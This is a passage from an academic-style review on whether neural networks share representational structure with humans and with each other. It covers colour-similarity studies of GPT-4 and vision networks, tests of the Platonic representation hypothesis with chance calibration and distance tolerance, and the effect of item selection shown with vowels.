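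A linear test of the same models gave a much more favourable result. A linear classifier using a single layer of Mistral-7B distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. This is compatible with the low alignment scores, because the classifier needs only one direction that separates warm from cool colours, even if the rest of the arrangement is wrong. Loyola and colleagues argue that layers whose colour arrangement is closer to LAB are also better at colour tasks, but their evidence is mixed. Only 12.5% of the 120 correlations between closeness to LAB and task performance were statistically significant.

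Low agreement with LAB also doesn't show that a model disagrees with people. In Kawakita and colleagues' study, LAB matched people's judgments on only four colours, and GPT-4 was closer to those judgments than LAB was by both measures.

The linear and scale criteria can give different results for models that take images as well as text. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) recovers human dimensions such as lightness, grain size and shininess from these models' similarity ratings. The paper notes that people and models may use the same dimensions but weight them differently. Different weights amount to a stretch, which counts as a difference under the scale criterion but not under the linear one.

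### Vision networks and the brain

Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) carried out the closest parallel to the GPT-4 study among vision networks. They compared sixteen networks with human colour judgments, using both rank correlation and Gromov–Wasserstein matching. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) reports that their results suggest that CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, comes closest to the fine detail of human judgments.

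Different networks came first in Igali and Shamoi's own comparison of eleven, which used a model of colour naming derived from a survey of 2,496 people. In that model, a colour can belong to several of 86 categories to different degrees. The two networks with the highest Spearman's correlation, both at 0.67, were masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. No other network scored above 0.58. But when Igali and Shamoi measured how tightly each network groups colours of the same category, the smaller of two CLIP networks came first and the masked autoencoders were among the lowest, though the margins of error overlapped.

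The results also depended on how the colours were presented. The smaller CLIP network's correlation was 0.40 for flat patches of colour and 0.56 for shaded spheres. A structuralist who wants to compare this network's colour space with a person's has to decide which of the two arrangements is the network's colour space, or explain why the network can have more than one.

*Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia* (Xu, October 2025) compared 31 vision networks with brain scans of 20 people who had seen nine colours. In one condition people only looked at the colours, and in the other they judged how similar each colour was to the one before. For each network, Xu took the layer that best predicts activity in the primate visual area V4, ranked pairs of colours by how similar the layer's responses to them were, and compared that ranking with the one from each person's brain.

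The average rank correlation was 0.020 when people only looked and −0.010 when they made judgments. Xu emphasises that 28 of the 31 networks scored higher in the looking condition, and infers that the networks are closer to pure perception than to perception during a task. But both averages are so close to zero that they show almost no agreement in either condition. Xu also compared all the networks with the same 20 brains, so the 28 higher scores are not independent pieces of evidence.

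Xu also infers a deep difference between artificial and biological vision, because most of the networks' similarity matrices reflect the symmetry of HSV, a colour space that places hues around a circle, and the brain matrices do not. But weaknesses in the brain data could explain both this difference and the low correlations. Nine colours give only 36 pairs, and the analysis used signals from the whole brain instead of from V4, where Brouwer and Heeger had found the colours arranged in a loop. The average brain matrices show no clear arrangement of the colours, so even a network with a perfectly human colour space might have correlated poorly with them.

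### What a match would show about experience

GPT-4's ratings are evidence about the structure of its answers, but its internal states may be structured differently. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge this because they had no access to the model's internal representations. The prompt also mentions what people had described, which may have encouraged the model to predict human ratings. A program that looked up each answer in a table of the 4,278 average human ratings would match people perfectly, even by the isometry criterion, without having any states arranged like colours.

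GPT-4 was not just applying a standard formula to the hex codes, because neither RGB nor LAB comes near its matching rate. A version of the model that received patches of colour instead of codes also matched people well, though slightly less closely. But the model could have learned how people rate colours from the many descriptions of colours in its training data. A neurophenomenal structuralist needs to know whether states inside the model are related to one another as colour experiences are. The studies of hidden layers are more relevant to that question than the ratings are, even though they report weaker matches.

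In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects more generally that language models' ability to produce colour similarities matching those of normal perceivers does not imply that they have conscious colour experiences. We can easily imagine a robot that identifies tomatoes as red and grass as green without experiencing anything.

Structuralists can agree with this, since their theory is about what experiences are like, not which systems have them. The colour-blind participants in Kawakita and colleagues' study support Allen's point. Only seven of their 93 colours matched those of neurotypical people, compared with 85 of GPT-4's. If a match were evidence of colour experience, we would have better evidence that GPT-4 has it than that colour-blind people do, though they certainly have it. The mismatch does suggest that colour-blind people's experiences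 differ in character from other people's.

Allen's doubts about human beings are a more direct challenge to structuralism. If two people's colour experiences could be inverted relative to each other and still have the same overall structure, a match between their judgments would not show that they see the same colours. A structuralist has to deny that two such people are possible, or say that the inversion would change the structure. No matching rate can settle this, because the dispute is about whether experiences with the same structure can still differ.

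### What the rest of the system does with the structure

Paßler and Doerig hold that a match in structure is not enough, even when the structure lies inside the system. They propose four criteria for deciding whether a neural structure could underlie the structure of experience: sensitivity, organization, exploitation and contextualization. All four concern how the rest of the system uses the neural structure.

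Sensitivity requires that changes in the structure affect later processing. The physical layout of neurons fails this test, because moving a neuron while keeping all its connections would not affect later processing. Organization requires that small changes in the structure have small effects and large changes have large ones. A lantern that shines more brightly the larger the approaching army meets this requirement, but a code in which one lantern means "by land" and two mean "by sea" does not.

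Exploitation requires later processes to use the relations between the states. Suppose activity in V4 has the shape of the colour circle, but later areas respond only to its strongest signal. They would then treat orange as no more similar to red than to blue. The circle in V4 would play no part in people's similarity judgments, however well it matched them. Paßler and Doerig point out that researchers have proposed such a mechanism for colour, so the match in V4 may be misleading.

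Contextualization requires saying what a structure's dimensions stand for, which depends on what feeds into the structure and what it affects. The axes of a two-dimensional space might run from red to green and from blue to yellow, or from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. Both are plausible, since Singh and Chopra found flat maps of both colours and emotions in language models. Comparing the shapes of two maps cannot show which is about colour, whether the comparison uses exact distances or only their order.

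Researchers have not yet shown that the colour circles inside language models meet these criteria. The classifier that separated warm from cool colours shows that the information is available in the layer, but not that the model uses it. To find out, researchers could replace a model's activity for orange in a middle layer with its activity for yellow, then ask it to rate how similar the colour is to red. If the circle shapes its judgments, the rating should change by about as much as the distance between orange and yellow predicts. If the rating doesn't change, the model must be getting its answer some other way.

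Experiments of this kind could also help to choose a criterion of sameness. If later layers respond only to which of two differences is larger, the ratios between the differences do not affect what the model does, and a structuralist who accepts the exploitation criterion has no reason to count them. If the ratings depend on the ratios, the rank-order criterion leaves out something the model uses. A brain and a language model may differ in whether they use the ratios. If one uses them and the other does not, the two do not have the same kind of structure, even if their matrices match perfectly.

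## What different neural networks share as the test gets stricter

The colour studies compared machines with people. Researchers have also compared neural networks with one another, using about a thousand pictures and captions instead of a few dozen colours. They applied criteria of different strictness to the same networks, so their results give some idea of how sameness decreases as the criterion gets stricter.

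### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one way of representing the world. The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, a photograph of a ball and a caption describing it are two shadows of the same ball, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text should represent the ball more similarly as they improve. One reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks that can do more have fewer options. Another is that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.

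Their definition of a representation would please a structuralist. They describe a network by its kernel, a table that gives the similarity of every pair of inputs. If $f(x_i)$ is the network's activity for input $x_i$, the entry for two inputs is

$$K_{ij}=f(x_i)\cdot f(x_j),$$

and the squared distance between them is $K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$. Two networks with the same kernel therefore have the same structure by the isometry criterion.

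The main test that Huh and colleagues ran is much weaker. For each of $n$ inputs, they found its $k$ nearest neighbours in network $X$ and in network $Y$, and calculated the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$s(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

With $k=1$, the overlap between the four shades in the earlier table and their copy stretched fourfold is 0.5, because only $B$ and $C$ keep their nearest neighbours. The copy in which only $D$ moved scores 1, because its distances stay in the same order.

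Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks. Those that performed well on more tasks shared more neighbours with one another. To compare vision with language, they gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the captions to language models, treating each picture and its caption as one item. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision network's neighbours among the pictures.

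*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out a gap between this claim and its evidence. Its criteria are ordered by strictness, much like the five nested criteria in this report. The ideal networks that Huh and colleagues describe would agree on all distances, which is the strictest criterion, but the evidence is neighbour overlap, which is close to the weakest.

Other critics accept that networks agree but doubt that they do so because they represent the same reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls this Platonic reading unmotivated, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may come from chance correlations. A structuralist asking whether two networks have the same structure doesn't need to explain why they share it, but does need to rule out chance.

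### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that chance affects some measures far more than others. They call a measure global if it uses the similarities between all items, and local if it uses only near neighbours. Centred kernel alignment, proposed by Kornblith and colleagues, is a global measure, and its score rises with the number of units in a network even when two networks have nothing in common. With many units and few items, unrelated patterns of activity all lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so the distances in one network look like those in the other. If the activity is random, with $d$ units in each network and $n$ items, the score is about $d/(d+n)$. In the comparisons of vision and language networks, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8, which would give chance scores from 0.16 to 0.89. Real activity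 is less spread out than random activity, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but it still grows with the number of units.

The neighbour overlap expected by chance doesn't depend on network width. If two networks are unrelated, each of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours in one has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among its $k$ nearest in the other, where $n$ is the number of items. With 1,024 items and $k=10$, the expected overlap is about 1%.

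Depth adds a second distortion. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 chances of a high score. Larger networks are usually both deeper and wider, so scores can rise with size even if the networks are not becoming more alike.

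Gröger and colleagues correct for both distortions by shuffling. They pair each picture with a random caption, using the same shuffle in every layer, compare all the layers again and record the highest score. They repeat this hundreds of times and find the score $c$ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. If $s$ is the score with the correct captions, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

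A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $c$ is 0.5, and a perfect score stays at 1.

They then repeated the comparison of vision and language using 12 language models and 17 vision networks, which gives 204 pairs. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to the vision networks. The table shows this correlation before and after calibration.

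| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Centred kernel alignment (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| The same measure with a standard correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on the same local neighbourhoods but not the same global arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agree on all distances also agree on neighbours, but the reverse need not hold.

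After calibration, the increase in global agreement with ability mostly disappears, but the agreement itself remains, since all 204 pairs scored above chance on the global measures too. Even the loss of the increase is open to dispute, because Shi and colleagues show that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. This happens because the chance level of that maximum also rises as activity spreads over more dimensions. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, and they could predict the drop by examining each model separately, without comparing it to any vision network. When they compared fixed layers instead, either middle or final, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

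Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the distances between neighbouring items match across networks. They used a version of centred kernel alignment that counts only very short distances, and for most pairs of networks the match was no better than chance. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because with so narrow a range, nearly every pair of different items counts as completely dissimilar. Raw scores are therefore close to 1 for any two networks, which leaves little to compare.

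### Tightening the agreement in distance

Neighbour overlap differs from the global measures in the table in two ways. It is local, and it ignores the sizes of distances, which the global measures all depend on. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these differences by adding a global measure that ignores size and by varying how closely distances must agree. It used the same 204 pairs, 1,024 pictures and captions, and calibration.

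Their global measure uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one piece. In persistent homology, these are also the links at which separate pieces merge as the threshold rises. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. For example, the tree for the four shades is AB, AC, CD, and the tree for the stretched copy is AB, AC, BD, so they share two of three links.

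To bring in distance, You and colleagues divide all the distances in each network by a typical large one, which removes overall scale. They then give each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree about its length. If the longer of the two lengths is $r$ times the shorter, the weight is

$$w=r^{-1/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. A perfect match always has a weight of 1. A link that is 1% longer in one network keeps 99% of its weight when $\tau=1$, but only 37% when $\tau=0.01$. With an unlimited tolerance, every shared link counts fully and the test reduces to neighbour or tree overlap. As the tolerance approaches zero, only links with the same relative length in both networks count, as the scale criterion requires.

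For each tolerance, the next table shows how much of the original agreement remained, averaged over all 204 pairs of networks, and how many pairs still scored significantly above chance.

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Neighbour agreement kept | Tree agreement kept | Pairs above chance (neighbours) | Pairs above chance (tree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 100% | 100% | 204 | 204 |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 204 | 204 |
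| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 204 | 204 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 204 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 204 | 174 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 183 | 82 |

The first row after "unlimited" shows roughly how much the distances differ. With $\tau=1$, an average weight of 0.856 corresponds to one distance being about 17% greater than the other. A difference this large far exceeds a tolerance of 0.01, so the steep fall further down the table is expected.

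Larger networks agree more about which items are close, but there is much less sign that they agree more about exactly how close. You et al. used a rank correlation to measure how consistently larger models within a family had higher scores. This correlation does not change if a stricter tolerance merely shrinks every score by the same factor. Between language model size and neighbour agreement, it was 0.91 with no distance requirement, 0.74 at $\tau=1$ and 0.29 at $\tau=0.0001$. Between vision network size and tree agreement, it fell from 0.89 to 0.85 and then to −0.17. The decline from the loosest to the strictest finite tolerance was statistically significant for both measures and both kinds of network. Chance may explain part of the decline, because the score at the strictest tolerance depends on the few links whose lengths happen to coincide almost exactly.

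Networks converge on relations at both the local and the global scale, but much less on distances, according to You and colleagues. Their evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks. The spanning tree used to test this always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links shared by two networks' trees. The tree therefore mostly repeats the local test, which also explains why the local and global scores were almost perfectly correlated across pairs of networks (0.968). The trees shared more of the remaining links than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number grows with network size.

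Stretching of the kind that You and colleagues tested is unlikely to be the main reason networks disagree about distances. Stretching matters to a defender of the linear criterion because two networks could have the same arrangement apart from a stretch that later layers undo. You and colleagues replaced ordinary distances with ones that give less weight to differences in directions where activity varies more around an item, which compensates for some kinds of stretching. Agreement fell even faster with these distances, to 3.2% for neighbours and 3.0% for the tree at $\tau=0.01$. The check doesn't rule out a single linear map between two networks.

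### If the networks had experiences

These experiments give no evidence that the networks experience anything. But suppose they did, and that the distances between their patterns of activity determined what their experiences were like. Two structuralists who accepted the same measurements could still disagree about how alike those experiences were. One who required only shared neighbours, and who counted partial overlap as partial likeness, would have to say that all 204 pairs of networks had somewhat similar experiences, and that the experiences of larger networks were more alike. One who required distances to match within about 1% would find very little likeness in the same networks, and much weaker signs that it grows with size.

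The first verdict would also apply to very different systems, since in every pair one network receives only pictures and the other only text. On the neighbourhood criterion, what it was like for the language model to read a caption would have something in common with what it was like for the vision network to process the picture. Huh and colleagues mention a limit on this kind of convergence: touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Captions are limited in a similar way, since "a red ball" leaves out the shade. Two networks could therefore represent the same scenes as similar and still represent shades of red differently, and a structuralist about colour would look at the shades.

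Neither structuralist could say that two of these networks had exactly the same experiences. If two networks shared only one neighbour in ten, the test would easily detect the overlap, because it would be ten times what chance predicts, but nine neighbours in ten would still differ.

Even the neighbourhood criterion becomes stricter as researchers add items. Shi and colleagues discuss a study by Koepke and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave*, in which overlap fell sharply on larger sets of pictures unless $k$ grew in proportion. Part of the reason is that the ten nearest of 100,000 pictures lie much closer to a given picture than the ten nearest of 1,000, so a larger set tests finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues conjecture that as the neighbourhoods shrink, the test becomes stricter than the topological criterion, and overlap at a fixed $k$ approaches 1 only if the two networks agree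 up to a local change of scale. If a smooth mapping between them stretches some directions more than others, overlap would then stay below 1 however many pictures there are, even though the spaces are topologically the same.

### Telling families of networks apart

A looser criterion should make different kinds of network harder to tell apart. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested this on 35 vision networks from six families, which differed in their design and in whether they had learned from labelled pictures. The networks processed 50 pictures from each category of a standard collection. For each measure of similarity, Wu and colleagues compared the scores of networks in the same family with the scores of networks in different families. One of their summaries, called d-prime, is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

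$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}.$$

| Measure | What it allows | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| Representational similarity analysis | any change that keeps the rank order of distances | 3.95 |
| Soft matching | pairing up the units of the two networks | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | rotation and reflection | 3.03 |
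| Linear prediction | any linear map | 2.02 |

The last three measures each find the best map from one network to the other, and the more maps a measure allows, the worse it separates the families. This is expected because the criteria are nested, and it counts against using the linear criterion to detect differences between networks.

The first row doesn't fit the pattern. Sameness of rank order is a weaker requirement than sameness up to rotation and scale, yet the measure based on rank order separated the families best. This is probably because a criterion determines only which pairs get a perfect score, and no two of these networks would get one. How fast the score drops for imperfect pairs depends on other features of the measure. A measure with a loose criterion can therefore be sensitive, so large differences in a study don't necessarily mean that its criterion was strict.

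Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a good measure should group networks by family. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, networks from different families may be alike, and a measure that separates them sharply may be picking up details of design. A structuralist has no reason to prefer a criterion because it distinguishes architectures, unless architectural differences affect experience.

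### Which items to compare

In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) argue that researchers have spent a decade focused on which measure to use, when they should have focused on which items to include in the table of distances. Each measure ignores certain transformations, but researchers must choose the items before they can apply any measure, and arguments about transformations can't settle that choice. They find that the choice of items can matter more than the choice of measure.

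To show that a choice leads to a wrong answer and not just a different one, Khaous and Wisniewski needed a case where the right arrangement is known in advance, so they used vowels. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel on a flat map. Phoneticians have measured these resonances since the 1950s, and they can be calculated from a recording without any of the networks under test. The map describes sounds, not how people experience them. Khaous and Wisniewski compared it with 27 representations of speech in fifteen languages. The Spearman correlation with the map was typically 0.90 for trained speech and audio networks, 0.85 for simple sound features that involve no learning, and 0.50 for untrained networks.

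They then tested how much the advantage of a trained network over simple sound features depends on the choice of vowels. Their English data has 28 vowel categories, from which they drew 500 random selections at each of several sizes. With five vowels, the average advantage was 0.0545, but the advantage typically differed by 0.146 between two selections. Using the same measure on the same recordings, one researcher could easily find a clear advantage for the trained network while another who chose different vowels found a clear disadvantage. The average advantage changed by only 0.005 between five vowels and 28.

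Researchers often discard very short vowels. In Polish, where the simple features were ahead, this shrank their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised every score, but by 0.12 for the six weakest representations and only 0.03 for the six strongest. Coarse categories therefore make a poor match look better. The same could happen with colours if researchers average all the reds and all the greens before comparing the two groups.

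The choice of measure had less effect on the main result. Khaous and Wisniewski calculated how much of the gap between an untrained network's score and a perfect score was closed by training. The share was 9.4% with Spearman's correlation, 8.7% with centred kernel alignment and 6.7% with Procrustes.

This seriously challenges anyone who treats the criterion of sameness as the main question, but the challenge is limited. The result about selections comes from one language, and the variation shrinks quickly as the selections grow. The standard deviation of the advantage was 0.144 with five vowels and 0.023 with twenty, partly because any two selections of twenty from 28 share at least twelve. The choice of vowels also didn't always matter more than the choice of measure. When Khaous and Wisniewski ranked the 16 representations left after excluding the controls, the rankings from two selections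 of fourteen vowels correlated at 0.84. The rankings from two measures applied to the same English vowels correlated at only 0.64. With five vowels, the correlation between selections dropped to 0.31.

The three measures are also similar. One depends on rank order, and the other two ignore rotations and little else. Khaous and Wisniewski didn't include a measure that compares only neighbours, or one that ignores all invertible linear maps, which would count almost any two wide networks as the same on 28 vowels. Agreement among three similar measures doesn't show that the choice between very different criteria is unimportant.

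*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives a more general reason to consider the items as well as the networks. A table of activity depends on both the network and the data it receives, so facts about the network alone are unlikely to explain why two such tables agree.

In principle, a structuralist can say which items belong in the comparison. If a colour experience is what it is because of its place among all possible colour experiences, the comparison should include all of them. But every experiment uses only a sample of colours, and a sample can mislead under every criterion. A network could match people perfectly on eight widely spaced hues and still arrange the shades between them differently.
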